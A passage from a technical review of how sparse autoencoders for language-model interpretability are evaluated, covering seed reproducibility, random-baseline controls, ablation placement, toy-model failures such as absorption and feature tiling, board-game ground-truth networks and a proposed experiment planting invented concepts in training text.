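Individual latents also change with the seed. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds share only about 30% of their latents. The figure depends on the matching rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes two rules based on Paulo and Belrose's. Under the looser rule, a latent counts as shared if it has any counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The stricter rule pairs latents one to one, separately by encoder and by decoder,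 and a latent counts as shared only if both pairings agree and both similarities exceed 0.7.

Latents that reappear when an SAE is retrained seem to matter most. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimates the probability that each latent reappears in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents, which are likely to reappear, carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text.

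An average similarity between two dictionaries means little unless we know what similarity to expect by chance. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.08 with the closest of 16,384 other random directions. For GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions and 32,768 latents, it is about 0.15, so a threshold of 0.7 is far above the chance level in both models.

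The 2026 paper *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports every similarity score next to the score for random dictionaries. In runs with little compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between decoders trained from different seeds was still within 1.5% of the random value. Longer training made the decoders more similar, but agreement on when latents fire and what they do improved more slowly. A replication that compares only decoder directions could therefore overestimate how much two SAEs agree.

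### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well an SAE can score when training can't freely choose its directions. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, while the encoder trains normally.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, while the firing thresholds and decoder train.
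- A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

Korznikov and colleagues trained the restricted SAEs on 500 million tokens, with 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B and 131,072 for Llama 3 8B. At layer 12 of Gemma, the best restricted SAE scored close to the ordinary one on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing with one latent (0.69 against 0.72) and editing with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability result comes from one run, with 200 latents per SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these metrics aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, but they don't reject SAEs themselves on that basis.

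The three comparisons don't all involve the same restricted version, as the full results for BatchTopK show:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

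No restricted version matches the ordinary SAE on every test. The version with a frozen decoder scores close to the ordinary SAE on probing but poorly on editing. The soft-frozen version scores well on editing, but far below the ordinary SAE on probing with five latents. Several scores reported together therefore give better evidence than any one alone.

Calling the soft-frozen decoder "random" also overstates how restricted it is. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still turn by up to 37 degrees. This gives it a perpendicular component of 0.6, which training can point in any perpendicular direction. A latent can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature that its starting direction didn't match at all. The absorbing latent for "short" carried the letter information even though its cosine similarity to the letter probe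 was much smaller than 0.6.

Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random direction has almost no chance of starting within 0.8 of a given feature, but a latent can be useful without being that close. Editing scores fall as the limit on decoder movement tightens, from 0.73 at a limit of 0.8 to 0.68 at 0.95, and to about 0.56 when the decoder can't move. The learned part of each direction therefore seems to matter for editing, even when it is small.

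On Llama 3 8B, the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.75 on probing and 0.52 on editing, compared with 0.77 and 0.53 for the ordinary one. The editing scores are hard to interpret because RAVEL, the editing benchmark, averages success at changing one attribute and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The ordinary SAE's 0.53 is barely better than that. One restricted Llama SAE failed to train, explained none of the variance and scored at chance on probing, but still scored 0.49 on editing.

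Across both models, the ordinary SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on editing. None of the six editing comparisons with a soft-frozen decoder was significant. But with only three seeds, a difference that isn't significant may still be real.

### A network that has learned nothing

The frozen SAEs still received activations from a trained language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) also removed what the language model had learned. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of a similar size. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, the input vectors that represent each token. As another control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise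 in place of each token's embedding.

In many settings, latents from the random networks were about as interpretable as those from the trained ones, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in the smallest models. A random network still turns the same token into similar activations, so an SAE can learn a latent for that token, and a language model can easily describe it. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks either preserve sparse structure in their input or add to it, and toy experiments gave some support to both ideas.

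A different measure, how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, did separate the trained networks from the random ones. In trained networks this spread increased in later layers, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract properties, but in random networks it stayed low because most latents responded to one or a few tokens. The SAEs may well have learned something real from the trained networks that the interpretability score did not measure.

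The study doesn't include GPT-2 or Gemma. For those models, the best version of this control would keep the trained embeddings and randomise everything else. A failure that appears equally often in the trained and randomised networks would come from the tokens and the SAE, and needn't involve anything the later layers learned.

### Where to ablate a latent

An ablation test should be harder to pass by chance because it measures an effect on the model. But a latent fires on many tokens, so researchers have to choose where to remove it, and they usually choose the token where it fires most strongly. Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that this token depends on the SAE, so two SAEs may be compared at different places in the text.

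Noël matched latents between six Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Matched latents fired most strongly on the same token in only 30% to 48% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. Even among latents with decoder similarities above 0.9, the highest rate was 60%.

To measure how the choice of token affects ablation results, Noël trained six TopK SAEs from the same starting weights, changing one setting in each, such as the learning rate or k. Because of the shared start, a given latent should represent much the same thing in all six. When the token was chosen separately for each SAE, 7.6% of the variance in ablation effects appeared to come from differences between SAEs in the effects of particular latents. When all six used the same token, this share was indistinguishable from zero. In Gemma 3 1B, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% with another way of choosing the shared token.

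These SAEs were trained on only 12 million tokens, and the comparison covers only latents that fire in all six of them at a common token. But the mismatch in Gemma Scope shows that the problem isn't limited to small training runs. Using sixteen times as much text didn't help either. The share of latents for which two of the six SAEs gave the same token fell from 18% to 10%.

The size of the intervention also matters, because removing a strongly active latent changes the activation more than removing a weakly active one. In one comparison, rarely firing latents had about 0.7 times the effect of latents from a random dictionary. After Noël divided each effect by the size of the change, the ratio was 1.7. A replication should therefore report the token, the size of the change, and the result with and without this correction.

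### Consequences for absorption, hedging and composition

The ablation test for absorption avoids the problem with tokens because the researcher removes latents at the word the model has to spell, but it has no noise estimate. The absorption rate could vary with how the words are split into training and test sets, how the probes are fitted and which missed words are sampled. Rerunning the test on the same SAE would show by how much.

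Differences between designs are easier to judge because Jin and colleagues trained each design with five seeds. If their ranges are standard deviations, a difference must be at least about 0.03 (1.46 × 0.02) to be reliable. BatchTopK and Matryoshka differ by five times that much, but the difference between OrtSAE and C²R is too small to be reliable.

The seed probably also affects which words an SAE absorbs. A latent for "short" responds to a rare surface pattern, and latents of that kind often fail to recur across seeds. A replication should therefore check for a similar absorption rate rather than the same list of words. Gemma Scope 2 has repeat seeds that would allow this check.

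Random directions can also show how much unrelated latents add to the projection score. In Gemma 2 2B, a random direction's cosine similarity with the probe has a standard deviation of about 0.02. If 80 unrelated latents each fire with a strength of 1, those that happen to point towards the probe contribute about 0.66 in total. A letter latent of the same strength with a cosine similarity of 0.6 contributes 0.6, so a word could score about 50% without any absorption. Chance could therefore inflate the score of any one SAE, but it can't explain why measured absorption falls as L0 rises, because the chance contribution grows with L0.

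A random network would provide a further check on the projection score but not on ablation, because ablation measures damage to the model's spelling and a random network can't spell.

A method from Korznikov and colleagues could strengthen the weak random baseline in the hedging test. They drew random decoder directions that follow the uneven variation in real activations. In Gemma, a frozen decoder of this kind explained 57% of the variance, compared with 43% for uniformly random directions. Using such directions in the hedging test would show how much of the measured shift comes from this uneven variation. Retraining two unchanged copies of the autoencoder on differently ordered text would show how far decoder directions drift anyway.

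The audit also weakens the null result for snap loss, which is meant to remove hedging. Most benchmark scores can't distinguish similar SAEs, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. Probing and interpretability scores also wouldn't reflect an improvement to the decoder alone.

The evidence for composed latents already passes some of these checks. The Meta-SAE for GPT-2 did far better than it could have on random directions, and 94% of latents had a close match in another SAE of equal width. The 94% is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because a latent can have a close match without meeting their stricter rule, and the SAEs also differed. Gemma Scope has no repeat seeds, so researchers can't run the same matching check on its SAEs.

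Neither check shows that the parts found by a Meta-SAE reflect something GPT-2 learned. To test this, a researcher could train an SAE on a copy of GPT-2 with its original embeddings and random weights elsewhere, then train a Meta-SAE on that SAE's decoder. If "Einstein" still split into "German", "scientist" and "starts with E", the parts could come from the embeddings alone.

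## Toy-model failures that no language-model test has reached

Three toy-model failures are hard to measure without a list of the features an SAE should have found. The SAE may never learn the rare features, it may have a latent that points along a feature without responding to it, or it may use many latents for a single curved feature. Tests with random networks and repeated seeds can show that a score reflects more than chance, but they don't produce such a list.

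### Rare features without a latent

In the more realistic data set from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of the four SAE designs missed more than 90% of the planted features, including nearly all the rare ones. The Matryoshka SAE found a few more of the moderately common features than the others did but missed some of the most common ones.

Reconstruction error barely reflects the loss of rare features. Features in this data set fire at rates from about once in 316,000 samples to once in 16, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The rarest half account for only about 0.7% of all firings. Since the features have similar strengths, an SAE could miss that half and still explain over 99% of the variance.

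*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues from theory and synthetic tests that SAEs generally can't recover every feature unless the features are extremely sparse. Sparsity helps when all the features are sparse, because fewer of them are active in the same sample. But an SAE can still easily miss a feature that is much rarer than the others, because learning it reduces the loss only slightly.

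We can't calculate the share of features that an SAE misses in GPT-2 or Gemma because we don't know how many features either model has. The nearest evidence comes from comparing SAEs with each other. In the stitching experiments on GPT-2, some latents in wide SAEs carried information missing from narrow ones, so the narrow SAEs were incomplete. But this comparison can't reveal a feature that every SAE misses, and SAEs of all designs tend to miss the same kind of feature.

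Researchers could instead list rare concepts and check which have a latent. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) cite a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in which SAEs learned concepts roughly in order of their frequency in text. This fits the toy result, but a list of concepts isn't a sample of the model's features. If a rare chemical has no latent, the SAE may have missed a feature, or the model may never have had one.

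The variance that an SAE leaves unexplained can't show whether the SAE misses most rare features either, because that variance could come from a very large number of rare features or from structure that doesn't fit the SAE's assumptions. The claim that SAEs miss most rare features in GPT-2 or Gemma is therefore untested.

### Matching latents that stay silent or have no effect

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* examines latents whose decoder directions match a planted feature. A small network compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and keeps 22 of the features. The study trains TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed activations and pairs each feature with the latent whose decoder direction is closest, ignoring sign. It then presents each feature alone 500 times and records whether the paired latent fires.

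In the experiment mentioned at the start, 2 of the 22 paired latents never fired in a well-trained SAE (k = 4), and 17 never fired in a degraded one (k = 13). All 22 matches in the well-trained SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. The paper's abstract implies that the 17 silent latents in the degraded SAE were also matched this closely, but only one of them was. In a rerun with stricter control of numerical differences, 18 features met the 0.90 threshold at k = 13, and three of their latents never fired. Silent latents therefore made up 9% of the good matches in the better SAE and 17% in the worse one.

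Both silent matches in the better SAE come from features that the network stored in opposite directions. Features 1 and 8, for example, have a cosine similarity of −0.9998. One latent matches both almost perfectly, but it can't take negative values, so it fires every time for feature 1 and never for feature 8. Ablating it has no effect on feature 8, but forcing it to a negative value raises the network's output for feature 8 about 310 times as much as it changes the other outputs on average.

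The matching rule may exaggerate the problem. Because it ignores sign, it could pair feature 8 with the latent for feature 1 even if a slightly less similar latent fires correctly for feature 8. The SAE has plenty of spare latents, and opposed pairs are common among the dense latents of GPT-2 and Gemma. Matching each feature only to latents that point the same way would show whether feature 8 has no latent of its own.

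A second toy result is even harder to interpret. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) plants 500 features, 50 of which affect the output, in 64 dimensions. It reports that none of 24 SAEs recovered any of those 50 features, even at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.3. In 64 dimensions, about one random direction in 130 exceeds that threshold for any given feature, so a few hundred random latents would usually include a match. Either the score considers only a small selection of latents or something went wrong in the experiment.

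This test requires the feature's direction, inputs that contain the feature alone, and the effect the feature should have on the output, none of which are available in a language model. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tries to replace all three for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using Bloom's public SAE. It covers 83 concepts, such as astronomy and beekeeping, with eight prompts that contain each concept and eight that don't. It uses the difference between the average activations on the two sets of prompts as the concept's direction, and words related to the concept as its expected effect.

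Only seven concepts had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to their estimated direction, and one of those seven latents never fired. That is a rate of 14%, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to 58%. A latent could also be silent because of absorption, or because eight prompts were too few to estimate the concept's direction. A single latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which suggests that some of the estimated directions reflect something other than their concepts.

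Other studies measure effects without this kind of matching. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a probe's direction for whether a statement is true changed a language model's behaviour on 18% of statements. Removing the 16 latents closest to that direction changed it on 7%. Removing 16 latents chosen for both their alignment and their influence on the output changed it on 12%, and removing random latents had almost no effect. The latents that best match a probe therefore aren't always the ones that affect behaviour most, but some of the gap may be because the direction is spread over more than 16 latents.

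*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) removes latents for single tokens in six language models and finds that the score for the corresponding token falls. But a latent for the same token can be necessary in one family of SAEs and redundant in another. We can't tell which SAE describes the model correctly without knowing how the model uses the token.

### Curved features that use up latents

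The toy models so far treat each feature as a single direction, but some properties may follow a curve through several dimensions. The days of the week, a standard example, could form a circle, with Monday next to both Tuesday and Sunday. The title of *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), a study of weekdays in GPT-2 XL and two other models, suggests that even this example's shape is in dispute.

An SAE can reconstruct every point on a circle with four latents, one at each end of two axes. But Michaud and colleagues found that an L1 SAE could lower its loss slightly by using more latents, each covering a short arc, which they call tiling. If a common curved feature can take up thousands of latents in this way, few may be left for rare features.

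They model training as a choice of how many latents nᵢ to give each feature i, which fires with probability pᵢ:

total loss = Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

Here Lᵢ is the loss on feature i when it fires. An ordinary feature needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. For a curved feature, they assume that the loss falls in proportion to n^(−β). They also assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)). If every feature is curved and β is smaller than α, the number of features that an SAE with N latents discovers grows only as

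N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many features.

One curved feature can be enough to cause this. In a simulation with α = 0.5 where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. Setting β = 0.05 reproduces this figure. With about 97 million latents already on the curve, adding one more reduces the loss by roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, measured relative to the frequency of the most common feature. Learning the three-millionth feature reduces it by about the same amount, so moving a latent from the curve to a rarer feature would not lower the loss.

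The result depends on the shape of the feature. In trained SAEs, the surfaces of six- to eight-dimensional spheres could hold at least 10,000 latents, with a β of about 0.05. When the distance from the centre also varied, as it would if the feature were stronger on some tokens than others, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic and say it is probably the strongest argument against the problem.

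The true feature frequencies, which determine α, and the shapes of the features, which determine β, are unknown for Gemma. Michaud and colleagues used latent firing rates in Gemma Scope as a substitute for feature frequencies. Between the 100th and 10,000th most frequent latents, the rates fell as rank^(−0.74) in one SAE and rank^(−0.57) in another. They inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative and put the SAEs in the harmless case. Neither estimate of α is reliable, because absorption and tiling would change how often latents fire.

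They also looked for latents crowded together on a curve. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a nearly identical neighbour. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the SAE they examined more closely, all of those neighbours were dead, so the pairs weren't dividing a curve between them. But this check could miss tiling in higher dimensions. Even 10,000 random points on an eight-dimensional sphere typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.94 with their nearest neighbours, and evenly spaced points would be further apart.

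In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence in another model. They first planted 48 shapes, such as circles and spheres, in 128 dimensions. SAEs represented each shape most compactly when about four latents were active. When more were active, several redundant latents fired for each point.

They then trained five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B and examined known properties such as temperature, colour and year. The SAEs spread each property over many more latents than it had dimensions. Some of the latents for year tracked the last digit, and others tracked the decade. This shows that SAEs can fragment a curved property in a language model, but not that the fragments displace rare features. To test that, a researcher would need to know which rare features the SAE could have learned instead.

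### Networks with known internal states

Researchers can work around the missing ground truth by studying a network whose task has a known state. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses two small transformers, one trained on lists of chess moves and the other on lists of Othello moves. The networks' input never includes the board, but probes can read the position of every piece from their activations.

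The study scores SAEs in two ways. Coverage takes the best single latent for each fact, such as "there is a knight on f3", and averages the F1 scores. Reconstruction predicts the whole board from latents that are at least 95% precise for some fact, even if each misses many cases. These are the best results:

| Score | Linear probe | SAE on the trained network | SAE on a network with random weights |
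|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The SAEs capture most of the information about the board, but they usually don't represent each fact with a single latent. For example, a latent might fire for a knight on f3 only when other pieces are on certain squares. Splitting, absorption and composed latents, whose status in GPT-2 is unsettled, could all produce this pattern, and the two scores don't distinguish between them.

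Later comparisons also show how much the result depends on the SAE. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) compared eight types of SAE on the Othello network at similar L0 values and found reconstruction scores from 0.46 to 0.94. They trained three of the SAEs themselves and took the other five from an earlier release, so the SAEs differed in more than design. Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage for Matryoshka SAEs on the board-game scores, although these SAEs greatly reduced absorption on Gemma. Piece positions may lack the parent-and-child structure that the Matryoshka design is meant to handle.

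A researcher can know the state of the board without knowing the network's features. The latents usually represent pieces as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. A researcher who scored them against colours on every move would count correct latents as failures. The networks are also much simpler than GPT-2 small, with 8 layers and 512 dimensions, and the Othello network has a vocabulary of 61 tokens.

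Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained two-layer transformers with 128 dimensions on formal languages with known rules, namely matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a simple fragment of English. TopK SAEs learned latents for variables in these grammars. One fired when exactly one more expression was needed to complete a sequence, and another fired only on adjectives.

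Changing these latents had no visible effect. When the researchers set the expression latent to zero, its maximum or the negative of its maximum, the network still completed each example with the right number of expressions. Changing the adjective latent didn't affect how many adjectives the network produced. Other latents may have carried the same information, so this doesn't show that the network didn't use the variables. The SAEs were also sensitive to training choices. For the bracket language, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions left about 50% of the outputs valid with one TopK setting but less than 0.1% with another.

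Compiled transformers provide more certain ground truth, because a program called Tracr writes their weights directly from a known algorithm. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) tests an SAE-based method on four such networks, for tasks like sorting and reversing short lists. The method perfectly identifies the attention components involved, but the paper doesn't test whether each latent matches a variable in the algorithm. These networks aren't trained and handle at most six tokens, so they may lack the overlapping features that make recovery difficult. An ordinary transformer trained to follow a known algorithm would be more realistic, because training would determine its feature directions.

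Tests on sentences with known contents are closer to the case of GPT-2 and Gemma than tests on board games are. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trains SAEs on sentence representations and defines each target concept as a word in a particular position, such as "actor" as the subject. TopK SAEs reconstructed the representations well, but their latents matched the target concepts less closely than those of SAEs trained with labels. As with board games, this could mean that the SAE missed the model's features or that the model doesn't use these concepts as features.

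### Planting a family of concepts in text

A researcher could control the concepts more closely by adding them to a language model's training text. Absorption suits this test because its toy model yields a precise prediction and nearly all the evidence from language models concerns spelling. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds on evidence that language models represent "corgi" as a direction for "dog" plus a direction for what distinguishes corgis. If so, a family of concepts added to the training text should have roughly the structure the toy model assumes.

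The parent concept could be an invented metal, and its children could be 40 invented tools. The experiment would have five steps:

1. Write passages in which objects made of the metal hum in the rain and each tool has its own use. Predicting the text then requires both concepts. The metal should also appear in ordinary objects, so that the parent often occurs without any of the children.
2. Divide the tools into five groups, made of the metal in 100%, 95%, 75%, 50% and 0% of passages. Mention every tool equally often, about once in 10,000 tokens, and state the material each time.
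3. Train a model the size of GPT-2 small on ordinary text mixed with these passages. Use probes and ablation to check that it represents the metal and the tools separately and uses both in its predictions.
4. Train SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with several seeds each and similar L0 values, until they converge. With 500 million training tokens, an SAE would see each tool about 50,000 times.
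5. On passages where a tool is made of the metal, measure how strongly the metal latent fires at the tool's name. Then ablate the tool's latent and check whether the model still predicts humming.

The toy model predicts that the metal latent will not fire for tools that are always made of the metal, once the SAE is wide enough to give those tools their own latents. Ablating a tool's latent should then make the language model less likely to predict humming. In the toy model, the general latent recovered about two-thirds of its strength when the specific feature fired without the general one 5% of the time. The metal latent should therefore fire more strongly in the 95% group, and at close to full strength in the 50% group. In SAEs too narrow to represent the tools separately, the metal latent's direction should instead lean towards the tools most often made of the metal, as expected from hedging.

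This pattern across the groups would confirm that absorption occurs for a property unrelated to spelling. If the wide SAEs have latents for the tools but the metal latent fires equally strongly in every group, the prediction is wrong for this model. *HiPACE* derives a boundary for such transitions in synthetic data and looks for its consequences in existing dictionaries, but a researcher could use the planted text to vary the cause directly.

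The 100% group needs an extra check, because the model might merge each of those tools with the metal. The researcher could write new passages in which one of these tools is made of copper. If the model still predicts humming, it has probably merged the two, and an inactive metal latent would not be evidence of an SAE failure.

A researcher could use the same model to test how rare a feature in a trained language model must be before SAEs miss it. They would plant unrelated concepts at frequencies from once in 10,000 tokens to once in 10 million, check which ones the model learns, and then check which of those have an SAE latent. This wouldn't give the share of GPT-2's own features that SAEs miss, because nobody knows how many of those features are equally rare.
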